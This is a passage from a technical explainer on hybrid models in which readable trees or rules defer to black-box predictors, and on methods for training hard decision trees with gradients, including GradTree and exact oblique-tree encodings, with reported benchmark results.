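The gap at full coverage doesn't determine the shape of the curve. For police stops, the small tree is only 2.3 points behind the best black box, a gap not much larger than the one for delinquency, yet the police-stop hybrids lost accuracy steadily from the start. In the delinquency data, most cases were easy and the difficult ones were concentrated in the remaining fifth.

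One delinquency hybrid used two rules to cover 80.0% of the children and was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.4% for XGBoost alone. With about 800 children in the test set, that is a difference of roughly two children, so it's safer to say only that the rules didn't reduce accuracy. A linear hybrid covered 85.5% with the same accuracy. A plain linear model reached 90.9% at full coverage, better than any of the black boxes, but it had 303 weights, far too many for anyone to follow.

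On the income data, a hybrid whose two rules covered 71.6% of people was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. The best small tree was also 85.0% accurate, and it covered everyone. Someone who could accept that accuracy might therefore prefer the tree because it explains every answer, although it could have up to 30 leaves and the hybrid had only two rules.

Wang and Lin also tried two text tasks, using XGBoost and a small neural network as the black boxes. The first was to predict whether readers had voted a Yelp review of a doctor useful. As coverage increased, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. One rule hybrid with XGBoost covered 64.9% of the reviews and was right 60.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its rules are readable but hard to believe. For example, one classifies a review as useful if it contains "age" but not "worth".

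The second task was to predict from critics' reviews whether a film would make money. Some rule hybrids did slightly better than the black box at low coverage, but the test set had only 124 films, so each film accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

### Three ways to grow a tree that defers

That work used rules and linear models as the readable parts. For decision trees, Schwartz and colleagues compared three methods, which differ in when they take the black box into account.

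The first, exact search, looks for the tree that minimizes $R + \lambda U$ plus a penalty for each leaf. It needs features with yes-or-no values. Each leaf answers or defers, whichever adds less to $R + \lambda U$, as in a defer tree. The search can skip some trees because every further split adds at least one leaf penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 and a leaf's errors and deferrals add 0.01 or less to $R + \lambda U$, splitting that leaf further can't help. If the search finishes and has no depth limit, it finds the best tree for the training data.

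The second method grows an ordinary CART tree without looking at the black box, then decides which leaves should defer. With a penalty, the program can decide each leaf separately by the same comparison. With a cap, it must choose the leaves whose deferral would prevent the most errors without deferring more cases than the cap allows. This is a knapsack problem, and trees have few enough leaves for a computer to solve it exactly. In the seven-case example, deferring the larger branch would prevent two errors but exceed a cap of three cases, so the program defers the smaller one.

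The third method changes how CART chooses its splits. Ordinary CART scores a leaf by its entropy, which equals the average of $-\log p(y)$ over the leaf's cases when the leaf gives each label its best probability. Schwartz and colleagues let the leaf also give a probability $p(\bot)$ to deferring. The score for a case with label $y$ becomes

$$-\log\big(p(y) + p(\bot)\,[b(x) = y]\big) + \lambda\, p(\bot),$$

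where the square bracket is 1 if the black box $b$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program uses whichever probabilities give the lowest average score. A formula gives the answer directly, so this method takes no longer than ordinary CART.

The best probabilities include some deferral exactly when the black box's true positive rate in the leaf exceeds its false positive rate by more than the penalty $\lambda$. If the clinic's network flags 90% of the ill patients in a leaf and 20% of the healthy ones, the difference is 0.7, so the best probabilities include some deferral at any penalty below 0.7. At higher penalties the score is the ordinary entropy. The method therefore favours splits that separate patients for whom the network is informative from those for whom it isn't.

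### How much a cleverer tree could gain

Schwartz and colleagues meant the second method to be a simple baseline, but it did surprisingly well. Their Theorem 2 limits how far it can fall behind an oracle, an imaginary program that knows the best tree and the best leaves to defer. The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions and uses these quantities:

- $g(t)$ is the lowest error rate that the converted tree can reach while deferring at most a share $t$ of cases, and $g^*(t)$ is the same for the oracle. Both are measured on the lower convex hull.
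- $\hat{R}$ is the error rate of the CART tree when it answers everything, and $R^*$ is the lowest that any allowed tree could reach. The difference between them is $\epsilon$.
- $\delta$ is how much the chosen set of deferring leaves can exceed the lowest possible penalized cost for that tree.
- $\alpha$ measures how unevenly the black box's errors are spread.

To calculate $\alpha$, take any way in which an allowed tree could divide the cases into regions $A$. For each region, compare the black box's errors there with the number expected if errors were spread evenly, and add up the excesses:

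$$\sum_A \max\Big(0,\; P(x \in A,\ b \text{ wrong}) - P(x \in A)\,P(b \text{ wrong})\Big).$$

The largest total over all such divisions is $\alpha$. The clinic's network makes 6 errors per 100 patients. If they were spread evenly, 2.4 of them would fall among the 40 patients outside the no-fever leaf. The network makes 4 errors there, an excess of 1.6 per 100 patients, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.016.

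The theorem is

$$g(t) - g^*(t) \;\le\; \hat{R}\,(1 - 2R^*) + \delta + \alpha \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{8}(1 + 2\epsilon)^2 + \delta + \alpha.$$

The proof first replaces the cap with a penalty. Each program has a curve of error against deferral. A straight line touches the converted tree's curve from below at $t$, and its slope is $-\lambda$ for some penalty $\lambda$. A parallel line that touches the oracle's curve from below is on or below that curve at $t$. The gap between the curves at $t$ is therefore at most the vertical gap between the lines, which is the difference between the two programs' penalized costs.

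The second step limits that difference. Suppose $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are zero. Deferring then adds the same loss per case everywhere, $z = R(b) + \lambda$, where $R(b)$ is the black box's error rate. The converted tree can answer everything, with a loss of $\hat{R}$, or defer everything, with a loss of $z$, so its loss is at most the smaller of the two.

The oracle can do better by deferring only in the worst regions, but even there, the most common label is right at least half the time. Each error avoided therefore requires deferring at least two cases, at a cost of at least $2z$, so the oracle's total cost is at least $R^*$ times the smaller of 1 and $2z$. The difference between the programs is largest when $z = \hat{R}$, where it equals $\hat{R} - 2\hat{R}R^* = \hat{R}(1 - 2R^*)$. Uneven errors and imperfect choices of leaves add at most $\alpha$ and $\delta$, respectively.

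If CART has found the best tree, then $\hat{R} = R^* = R$ and the limit is $R(1 - 2R)$. Even without a theorem, the gap can't exceed $R$, because a tree that never defers meets any cap and has an error rate of $R$, and the oracle's error rate can't be below zero.

| Error rate of the best tree, $R$ | Limit without the theorem | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 4.5 points |
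| 20% | 20 points | 12 points |
| 25% | 25 points | 12.5 points |

The worst case is a loss of 12.5 points, which would be serious in a clinic. For accurate trees, the theorem barely improves on the obvious limit. It gives a reason to use a cleverer method when errors are uneven, but it doesn't explain why the methods performed almost equally well in practice. The experiments are better evidence of how small the difference is.

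### What the three methods achieved

Schwartz and colleagues ran the comparison on 20 datasets and averaged the results over 15, leaving out two on which exact search ran out of memory and three artificial puzzles known as the MONK problems. Most of the black boxes were random forests, and none was a neural network. The trees used only yes-or-no features, so a measurement such as blood pressure became "above the median" or "not above the median". CART appears twice, once using entropy to measure how mixed a leaf is and once using a similar formula, the Gini index.

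| Coverage required | Exact search | CART (Gini), deferral added later | CART (entropy), deferral added later | Deferral-aware CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all levels | 85.39% | 84.84% | 84.86% | 85.44% |
| At least 25% | 86.08% | 85.35% | 85.46% | 85.15% |
| At least 50% | 85.36% | 85.14% | 85.25% | 84.62% |
| At least 75% | 84.13% | 83.93% | 83.93% | 83.01% |

The averages over all levels of coverage, in the first row, are within 0.60 points of one another. Deferral-aware CART comes first in that row but last in the other three. For the first row, the best tree at each level was picked using the test cases, which favours a method that happens to produce a greater variety of trees. The small lead in that row is therefore no reason to prefer deferral-aware CART.

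Raising the required coverage from 25% to 75% lowered average accuracy modestly, by 1.4 to 2.1 points depending on the method, but results varied widely across datasets. On five of them, all the methods had identical scores. Deferral-aware CART beat ordinary CART by about 11 points on sonar readings but lost to it by more than 4 on tic-tac-toe positions. The sonar test set had only 63 readings, and no method won consistently on the small datasets.

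The MONK problems are designed so that single features are weak predictors of the label, as the guiding feature is in the three-germ example. Ordinary CART picks one feature at a time, so it can miss the pattern. Averaged over all levels of coverage, exact search scored 100% on the first problem, against 94.1% for ordinary CART with either Gini or entropy. On the second, exact search scored 72.5%, against 51.6% for CART with Gini and 54.3% with entropy. On the third, where the rule is simpler, ordinary CART scored slightly higher than exact search.

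To test the role of uneven errors, Schwartz and colleagues built a dataset on which the black box is always right for half the cases and guesses on the other half. One of the tree's features, $z$, is a yes-or-no marker of which half a case belongs to. It is unrelated to the label, so ordinary CART gains nothing by splitting on it. The other 12 features are noisy copies of a hidden class that matches the label 75% of the time.

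At 50% coverage, a tree that defers the right half can reach at most 87.5% accuracy, because the black box gets all of its cases right and the tree gets at most 75% of the others. A tree that ignores $z$ can't exceed 75%, because the black box then gets only three quarters of its cases right. Here $\alpha$ is at least 0.125. Both exact search and deferral-aware CART found the split and clearly outperformed ordinary CART. Schwartz and colleagues haven't found a real dataset where this happens, so a builder could start with ordinary CART and check whether the black box's accuracy varies much between groups.

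They also compared trees with rule lists on 13 datasets, three of which used a neural network as the black box. At equal coverage, the trees led by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average, but the lead came from small datasets. On the four largest, no difference exceeded 0.4 points. The choice between a tree and a rule list can therefore depend on which one readers find easier to understand.

How the features are prepared may matter more than either choice. On a dataset of spam emails, trees with yes-or-no features were right 93.6% of the time at 30.5% coverage but only 83.0% of the time at 79.8% coverage. Their average over all coverage levels was about 87.5%. In the comparison with rule lists, the trees could split on exact values and had better-tuned settings. Their average there was about 94%, close to the 94.7% of the black box alone. Some of that gain may come from the tuning, but crude features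 can cause part of the accuracy loss that seems to come from readability.

### The birds and the networks around the tree

The bird classifier is the most direct test of these trees with neural networks. As reported earlier, the system matched the accuracy of an older design with a 60,000-parameter network when its depth-8 tree classified 57% of the photographs. An Inception v3 network with 22.2 million parameters classified the other 43% from the pixels. The 60,000 parameters are only those of the older design's last stage, which predicts species from concepts. Designs of that kind tend to be less accurate than an unrestricted network, so at 57% coverage the system may still be less accurate than the best black box.

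Two photographs of kingfishers show how the system divides the work between the tree and the pixel network. The answers to the tree's first four questions are the same for both birds, and the fifth question is whether the back is grey. The tree correctly classifies the first bird as a green kingfisher. The second bird has a grey back, and after two more questions the tree defers to the pixel network, which recognises a belted kingfisher. A reader can see that the grey back sent the second bird down a different path, but not how the network distinguished it from other birds.

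Even for the first bird, the explanation starts from concepts that another Inception v3 network detected, and Schwartz and colleagues note that a path can misdescribe the bird even when it leads to the right species. The 57% therefore covers answers that a reader can trace back to the concepts, but not to the pixels.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage counts every case equally, although some matter more than others. The clinic's tree covers 60% of all patients, including 57 of the 67 healthy patients (85%) but only 3 of the 33 with pneumonia (about 9%), and it misclassifies all three as healthy. The clinic can explain most of its findings that a patient doesn't have pneumonia, but none of its pneumonia diagnoses.

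One of Wang and Lin's hybrids for the income data has the same pattern. Both of its rules predict an income of $50,000 or less, so every prediction of a higher income comes from AdaBoost without an explanation. If a bank used such a system to approve loans, it could explain many refusals but no approvals. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is entitled to an explanation, which can't be determined from the 71.6% coverage.

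Full coverage can also be worthless. On a thyroid disease dataset, all the methods that Schwartz and colleagues tested reached 93.9% accuracy at 100% coverage. Only 6.1% of the people in the data were ill, so a readable tree that called everyone healthy would get the same score while missing every patient.

The deferred cases are often also the hard ones. Heile and colleagues found that their single defer tree had far higher error rates on the cases it deferred. A builder can reveal these problems by reporting coverage and errors separately for each true label and for each answer. The clinic could also count a missed case of pneumonia as, for example, ten errors when it grows the tree. Answering in the no-fever leaf would then count as 30 errors instead of 3. If the network's two errors there were also missed cases, deferring would count as 20 errors plus the deferral penalty, so the tree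 would defer there at any penalty below 1/6 per patient, compared with 1/60 before.

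## Why gradient descent cannot train a tree directly, and the substitutes

Most of the hybrids so far fitted a tree to predictors that were already trained. Training a tree and a network together could work better, because the network could specialise in the cases that the tree sends it, and the tree could learn which choices help the network. However, gradient descent, which trains the network, cannot directly train a hard tree because the tree's splits provide no useful gradient.

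### A threshold with no slope

Suppose the clinic is training its routing tree on five patients aged 35, 48, 57, 63 and 71, and the first question is whether the patient is over 60. Every threshold between 57 and 63 sends the same patients to the same networks, so the loss is the same throughout that range, say 1.2. Lowering the threshold to 56 would send the 57-year-old to the network for older patients. If that network suits this patient better, the loss might drop to 0.9. But gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current threshold, and at 60 that slope is zero, so the threshold never moves.

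In symbols, let $h$ be 1 if feature $x_j$ is above the threshold $b$ and 0 otherwise. The answer is $\hat{y} = h f_1(x) + (1-h) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two networks, and the slope of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}\,\big(f_1(x) - f_2(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial b}.$$

The last factor is undefined for a patient exactly at the threshold and zero for every other patient, so the formula multiplies even a large network error by zero. The network that answered can still learn, because its weights affect $\hat{y}$ smoothly.

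Choosing which feature to test is a second obstacle. If age is feature 1 and temperature is feature 2, a small step can't lead from one to the other, because there is no feature 1.5. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, lists both obstacles and a third that is easier to fix. An ordinary leaf holds a class name, which can't change slightly, so the leaf has to hold a probability for each class instead.

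CART doesn't use gradients, but it needs a fixed label or loss for every case. If the network changes after each small training step, a tree fitted to its old losses is soon out of date. Some builders train a neural selector first and then distil it into a tree, as with TREACT. The methods below all try to give the tree a usable gradient.

### Soft gates and their temperature

The oldest substitute is a soft gate like those in Frosst and Hinton's tree, written here for a single feature:

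$$g(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x_j - b}{T}\right).$$

The answer becomes the blend $g f_1(x) + (1-g) f_2(x)$. The number $T$, which researchers call the temperature, is the inverse of Frosst and Hinton's $\beta$, so a higher temperature makes the gate change more gradually. Moving the threshold by a year now changes the gate by about $g(1-g)/T$. For a threshold of 60:

| Patient's age | Gate at $T = 5$ | Change per year | Gate at $T = 0.5$ | Change per year |
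|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.98 | 0.035 |
| 70 | 0.88 | 0.021 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.000000004 |

At the higher temperature, both patients influence the threshold, but the tree is far from hard. At the lower temperature, the tree is nearly hard, but the 70-year-old has practically no influence on the threshold. Builders therefore often start with a high temperature and reduce it during training, a practice called annealing.

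The choice of feature can be softened too. Each node gets a score for every feature, and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. During training, the node tests a weighted mixture of age, temperature and all the other features. At the end, the builder has to replace this mixture with a single feature.

*Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018) splits on every feature, which avoids having to choose among them. The method cuts each feature into intervals and gives every interval a score. With cut points at 0.33 and 0.66, the scores for a value $x$ are $x$, $2x - 0.33$ and $3x - 0.99$. If $x$ is 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.51, so the middle interval, which contains $x$, has the highest score. A softmax with a temperature of 1 turns these scores into weights of 31%, 37% and 32%. At a temperature of 0.01, the middle interval gets practically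 all the weight. Gradient descent can move the cut points because the weights change smoothly with them.

Every combination of intervals, one per feature, is a leaf. With one cut point per feature, 10 features give 1,024 leaves and 20 give more than a million. For datasets with more than 12 features, Yang and colleagues therefore used a vote among ten trees, each using ten randomly chosen features, which is much harder to read than a single tree.

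On the ten narrower datasets, their single tree was more accurate than an ordinary tree on five, less accurate on four and equal on one. On three of the four wider datasets, the vote did much worse than an ordinary tree. For example, when predicting the type of forest cover, the vote was right 49.0% of the time and the ordinary tree 93.9%.

### The tree that trains and the tree that runs

A soft tree can be right while the hard tree made from it is wrong. Suppose a patient's gates are 0.6 for one leaf, which gives pneumonia a probability of 0.4, and 0.4 for another, which gives it 0.9. The soft tree's answer is

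$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.60,$$

which is a yes. The hard tree sends the patient to the leaf with the larger gate and gets 0.4, which is a no. If the patient does have pneumonia, the training program counts this as a correct answer and has little reason to fix the split.

Annealing can expose the mistake while gradient descent can still correct it. Cutting the temperature to a tenth raises the larger gate from 0.6 to about 0.98, and the blended answer falls to 0.41. The loss then reflects the mistake, and the gate still has some slope because this patient is close to the threshold.

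Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, measured how much accuracy adaptive neural trees, which have a small network at each node, lose when hardened. Over eight datasets, the soft trees averaged 88.3% accuracy and the hardened ones 85.4%. Hardening did not lower accuracy on two of the datasets. On readings from vehicle sensors, it lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 76.4%, and the hardened trees varied by about 10 points between runs, so some of them must have lost far more than the average.

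Soft selectors also train the predictor on inputs that it will never receive in use. Suppose a gate gives the X-ray a weight of 0.6 and the blood panel 0.4. The predictor receives a dimmed X-ray and blood values multiplied by 0.4. A white-cell count of 12, which is high for an adult, becomes 4.8, which is normal. After hardening, the predictor receives the same patient's X-ray at full strength and no blood panel, a combination on which it may never have trained.

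With routing, the equivalent problem is that the networks learn to be accurate when blended, but the hard tree uses only one of them. For example, one network may answer too low because another answers too high.

### Hard choices with a borrowed slope

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice and invents a slope for it. In the forward pass, which computes the answer, the program rounds the gate $g$ to 0 or 1. In the backward pass, which computes the slopes, it ignores the rounding:

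$$h = \text{round}(g), \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial g} \approx 1.$$

In the example above, the gate of 0.6 rounds to 1, so the answer is 0.4. With a true label of 1 and a squared-error loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the answer is $2(0.4 - 1) = -1.2$. Multiplying this by the difference between the leaves, $0.4 - 0.9 = -0.5$, gives 0.6, which is positive, so the program lowers the gate. Once the gate drops below 0.5, the patient goes to the other leaf and gets the right answer.

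The predictor now always receives one complete panel, as it will in use, and the training loss is that of the hard tree. But the estimator's slope differs from that of the function the program computed. It implies that lowering the gate from 0.60 to 0.59 would be a small improvement, when the change would have no effect.

The estimate also depends on the leaf that the patient didn't reach, so the program has to run that leaf's network too. The 0.9 may be meaningless if that network has never trained on similar patients. For a tree that picks panels, the program estimates the value of an unread X-ray from how the predictor would respond to a faint trace of it, which may be a poor guide to its response to the whole image.

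### Random choices

Another approach makes the selector choose at random during training, so that it tries the alternatives. Suppose it should pick option $k$ with probability $p_k$. One way to do so is to draw a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 for each option, calculate $G_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, and pick the option with the largest $\log p_k + G_k$. The Gumbel relaxation, named after the distribution of $G_k$, replaces that pick with the weights

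$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + G_k)/T\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log p_i + G_i)/T\big)}.$$

For any draw, the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one option. Builders can also combine this with the straight-through estimator by making a hard random choice in the forward pass and using the smooth weights in the backward pass.

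Marton argues that the noise suits problems with real uncertainty better than it suits trees, where a patient's age is either over 60 or not. Errors also build up on the way down. If each node sends a patient along the usual branch 90% of the time, the patient follows the whole usual path through five levels only 59% of the time. The lower nodes then keep receiving cases that don't belong to them.

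The score-function estimator, usually known as REINFORCE, needs no smooth version of the choice. The selector picks $s$ at random with probability $p_\theta(s \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, and the program observes the loss. It then makes choices with a low loss more likely and choices with a high loss less likely, using

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[(L - c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s \mid x)\big].$$

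Any constant $c$, called a baseline, leaves the average unchanged. This method needs only the loss from the selector's choice, so it works even if the predictor is a physics simulator that provides no gradients. On average, the estimate is also exactly right for the random selector. The builder must still replace that selector with a fixed tree at the end, so a gap like the one for soft trees can remain.

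The drawback is variance. Suppose a selector picks an X-ray with probability $\sigma(a)$ and a blood panel otherwise, and the two are currently equally likely. If the loss is 0.3 with the X-ray and 0.5 with the blood panel, the true slope with respect to $a$ is −0.05, so $a$ should rise. Without a baseline, a draw that picks the X-ray gives an estimate of 0.15, and one that picks the blood panel gives −0.25. These estimates average to the true slope, but the X-ray estimate has the wrong sign, so half of the draws would lower $a$.

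With a baseline of 0.4, both draws give exactly −0.05. In real problems the draws still differ, because the loss also varies from patient to patient and depends on many choices at once. Panda and colleagues rule out REINFORCE for their trees because of its variance.

Lei and colleagues trained their text selector, which marked words in beer reviews, with REINFORCE. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced REINFORCE with a random weight for each word. The program draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly past both ends, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many words therefore get a weight of exactly 0 or 1, and the weights in between provide a slope for gradient descent to follow.

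Bastings and colleagues compared this with their own version of the older method, matching the share of words that each selected. For reviews of a beer's appearance, 98.1% of the words selected by the new method were in passages that people had marked as relevant, compared with 94.8% for the older method. For palate, the figures were 89.8% and 80.5%. Both the selector and the predictor were neural networks, so these results are evidence about the training method, not about trees.

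The method also doesn't completely remove blended evidence. During training, a word with a weight of 0.3 reaches the predictor at 30% strength. After training, the system picks the most likely option for each word instead of sampling, and one of those options is still to keep the word at partial strength, alongside dropping it or keeping it whole.

### GradTree

Marton's method, GradTree, uses the straight-through estimator to train hard trees that test one feature per node. During training, each node stores a score $a_j$ and a separate threshold $b_j$ for every feature, so a node that switches from age to temperature already has a threshold suited to temperature. With a single shared threshold, the node would keep its age threshold of 60 and start by testing whether the patient's temperature was over 60 °C.

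In the forward pass, the program turns the scores into weights, most of them exactly zero, then sets the largest to 1 and the rest to 0. If $z_j$ is the result for feature $j$, the node computes

$$h = \text{round}\Big(\sigma\Big(\sum_j z_j\,(x_j - b_j)\Big)\Big).$$

Since only one $z_j$ is 1, this is an ordinary test on one feature. The backward pass ignores both hard steps, so every score and threshold in the tree can change at once. Training starts with a full tree, and afterwards the program removes the branches that no training case reaches.

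This representation is called dense because it stores many more numbers than the finished tree needs. A five-level tree has 31 nodes, so with 20 features the program adjusts 620 scores and 620 thresholds to produce at most 31 tests.

Marton compared GradTree with other methods by macro F1. The table shows averages with tuned settings. The first three rows are versions of the same tree that treat the discrete choices differently:

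| Method | 22 two-class datasets | 14 datasets with more classes |
|---|---|---|
| GradTree (straight-through) | 0.771 | 0.699 |
| Soft feature choice, gradually hardened | 0.759 | 0.601 |
| Straight-through with Gumbel noise | 0.569 | 0.297 |
| CART | 0.755 | 0.722 |

Gumbel noise did very badly, as expected from Marton's argument. Gradual hardening did nearly as well as the straight-through estimator with two classes but clearly worse with more than two. On the two-class datasets, GradTree also beat a search for optimal trees of up to four levels (0.723) and an evolutionary search (0.670).

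GradTree had the best score on 13 of the two-class datasets and CART on six, but CART had the better average score on datasets with more than two classes. Marton attributes this to GradTree's dense representation, which has more parameters to adjust as the number of features and classes grows. GradTree took an average of 35 seconds to train, while CART took less than one second.

GradTree adjusts all the splits together, so it can find combinations of features that CART misses. On data about survival after a heart attack, CART split first on a score for how well the heart wall moves. GradTree split first on fluid around the heart, then used different thresholds for the wall-motion score in the two branches. GradTree scored 0.658 and CART scored 0.555, though both results varied by about 0.11 between runs.

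On 19 harder datasets, with default settings, GradTree scored lower than CART (0.725 against 0.749). Marton's extension GRANDE, which trains many such trees together, scored 0.793, and a random forest scored 0.762. GRANDE weights its trees differently for each case. For one suspicious website, a single two-level tree accounted for 94% of the prediction, which makes that case fairly easy to explain. But GRANDE as a whole is a black box, because a reader can't know in advance which tree will dominate.

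GRANDE normally applies the estimated slopes using Adam, a version of gradient descent that averages recent slopes and adjusts the step size separately for each stored number. With plain gradient descent, its average score fell from 0.793 to 0.463. Marton's explanation is that each case affects only a few of the stored numbers, so most of them rarely receive a useful slope.

### Oblique trees written exactly as networks

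Panda and colleagues avoid both soft gates and invented slopes by rewriting an oblique tree as a network that always picks the same leaf as the tree. For each node $i$, the network computes the weighted sum $I_i(x) = A_i \cdot x + b_i$, which is positive if the input should go right and negative if it should go left. It splits this sum into two nonnegative numbers, $\max(0, I_i)$ and $\max(0, -I_i)$. Each leaf's score is the sum of these numbers over all the nodes, except those for turns that contradict the path to that leaf.

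The clinic's tree is a simple case in which each sum uses one feature. For a 30-year-old with a temperature of 36.8 °C, the age node gives $30 - 60 = -30$ and the temperature node gives $36.8 - 38 = -1.2$. Their absolute values add up to 31.2.

| Leaf | What its score leaves out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 30, because the patient is under 60 | 1.2 |
| Fever | 1.2, because the patient has no fever | 30.0 |
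| No fever | Nothing | 31.2 |

The correct leaf keeps the full total, and every other leaf loses at least one positive number, so the correct leaf scores highest. To classify a case, the network gives each class the score of its highest-scoring leaf and picks the class with the highest score.

The final choice is still abrupt, as in any neural classifier, but training uses the scores behind it, which change smoothly with the weights. "Approximation-free" therefore means that the network in training and the hard tree give the same class for every input, though gradient descent may not find the best tree.

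Panda and colleagues compared their trees with CART and with DGT, an earlier method that trains oblique trees by the straight-through estimator. The last column gives the largest number of feature weights that the new tree's splits can contain:

| Task | Exact encoding | DGT | CART | Weights in the splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which way a loaded scale tips | 90.2% | 88.6% | 74.9% | 12 |
| Moves in Connect Four | 82.0% | 79.5% | 74.0% | 32,130 |
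| Printed letters | 89.2% | 86.1% | 70.1% | 16,368 |
| Handwritten digits | 96.2% | 94.0% | 85.6% | 198,900 |

On the eight larger tasks, which include the last three in the table, the new trees were on average 1.4 percentage points more accurate than DGT. This comparison is the fairest test of the training method because both methods produce oblique trees of the same depth. The larger lead over CART is partly due to the oblique splits. The CART results also come from earlier papers.

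Oblique splits become harder to read as the number of features grows. The tree for the scale has only three splits, each with four weights, and a patient reader could follow it with a calculator. Oblique splits suit this problem because the answer depends on comparing the scale's two sides. In the digit tree, a single path has eight tests with 780 weights each, or 6,240 weights in all, which is far too many to follow. Panda and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for images.

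#### When a leaf holds another model

The exact encoding solves the problem only when the tree outputs the class itself. If each leaf instead holds a model $r_\ell(x)$, as in a tree that routes inputs to networks, the output is $\sum_\ell h_\ell\, r_\ell(x)$, where $h_\ell$ is 1 for the chosen leaf and 0 for the others. A small change in the leaf scores does not change any $h_\ell$, so the gradient with respect to those scores is again zero.

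For this case, Panda and colleagues blend the models at the few leaves with the highest scores. Training starts with the top four leaves and gradually reduces the number to one. The tree then stops learning, and only the leaf models continue. Each leaf model trains first on the cases for which its leaf scored first or second, and then only on the cases that the tree sends to it.

They also call this approximation-free, because the gradients at each stage are those of the function the program is computing. But a blend of two leaves isn't a hard tree, so the last step still switches abruptly from soft to hard. The extra training lets the leaf models adjust to that change while the splits stay fixed.

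In the tests, the leaf models were linear formulas that predicted a number. On 15 datasets, the blend usually did slightly better than the straight-through estimator, and on two it did much better. On data from CT scans, it reduced the typical error from 1.45 to 1.09. In one run on the same data, it ended with 20 leaves that each handled more than 180 cases, while the straight-through estimator ended with eight. That estimator updates only the chosen leaf's model, so the other models stay poor and training rarely shifts cases to them.

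In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect on the splits, Panda and colleagues took a tree with known weights, changed the two weights at its root, and kept everything else fixed. Training with a blend of two leaves moved the root steadily back towards the right weights, while training with the straight-through estimator settled on wrong ones.

### Training a tree and a network together

The closest of these tests to joint training used control tasks. Panda and colleagues trained oblique trees with soft actor-critic, a method in which one model learns to choose actions and a neural network, called the critic, learns to score them. Here the tree chooses the actions, and it adjusts its weights using the gradient of the critic's scores. On a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the tree scored 325 with the gradual blend and 315 with the straight-through estimator, and a neural controller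 also scored 315.

This shows that a hard tree can learn from a network that is still learning. However, the tree needs the critic only during training, and the finished tree acts without it, using a linear formula at each leaf. Its seven levels of splits over 24 features can contain 3,048 weights, so it isn't a readable selector either.

Marton joined GRANDE to an image network and trained the two together to classify skin lesions from photographs and patient records. Marton reported that this worked better than using common neural networks for the records. But the trees and the image network work side by side, and the trees don't choose what the image network sees. In 2018, Yang and colleagues had proposed connecting their trees to an image network, but left it as future work.

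None of these experiments trains a single short tree, with one feature per test, to choose the evidence or the network for a neural predictor that is being trained at the same time. GradTree could train such a tree because it provides gradients for hard tests on single features. Its published comparisons with CART measure only the tree's own predictions, so they don't show how well it would select evidence or a network.

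## What goes wrong when selector and network learn from each other

GradTree and similar methods give a hard tree usable gradients, but this doesn't guarantee that the selector and predictor will work well together. The loss that guides the selector depends on what the predictor has learned so far, and the predictor learns only from the evidence the selector passes on. If the selector starts with a poor choice, the predictor adapts to it, and better choices then produce a higher loss.

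Suppose the clinic's untrained tree happens to order a blood panel for everyone. The network learns to read blood values and never receives an X-ray. If the tree then orders an X-ray, the network's answer is little better than a guess, so the loss rises and training moves the tree back to blood panels. The slope is correct, because X-rays make this network's answers worse and would help only a network that had learned to read them.

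### Interlocking

Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, named this trap interlocking. They studied systems like that of Lei and colleagues, in which a neural selector marks part of a text and a neural predictor classifies the text from that part alone. Their smallest example has two sentences, and the first is more informative. The table shows the loss for each combination:

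| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

A system that starts with a loss of 2 stays there, because changing only the selector raises the loss to 10 and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. Both have to change together to reach the best combination.

Gradual changes may not help either. Suppose the selector picks sentence 1 with probability $p$, and the training program always switches to whichever of the two predictors has the lower average loss. The system's loss is then

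$$L^*(p) = \min\big(20 - 19p,\; 2 + 8p\big).$$

This loss is 2 at $p = 0$, rises to about 7.3 at $p = 2/3$, and falls to 1 at $p = 1$. If $p$ starts at 0.5, the slope is +8, so gradient descent lowers $p$ until the selector always picks the worse sentence. This happens even though every slope is exact and the predictor is always the best one available.

Yu and colleagues proved that this loss is always concave in the selector's probabilities, so it can peak between two pure choices but never dip. For any fixed predictor the loss is a straight line in $p$, and the lowest of several straight lines can only bend downwards. But a single straight line is also concave, and a predictor that could learn both sentences fully would have a loss of $2 - p$, which leads the selector straight to the right choice. The theorem therefore shows that traps are possible, but how common they are depends on how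 well the predictor learns from evidence it rarely receives.

Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for aroma or palate but the first sentence is usually about appearance. In one test, they trained the predictor on first sentences alone for up to 20 passes through the data, then trained the selector and predictor together. In the other, they put a comma at the start of most positive reviews and a full stop at the start of most negative ones. This clue was right at most 80% of the time, so it was less useful than the passage about aroma or palate.

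The paper compares the older design with its own, A2R, which adds a second predictor during training. That predictor receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it can keep learning from sentences that the selector rarely picks. The selector learns from the second predictor's loss, plus a penalty when the two predictors disagree. After training, the selector works only with the first predictor, which reads the selected text.

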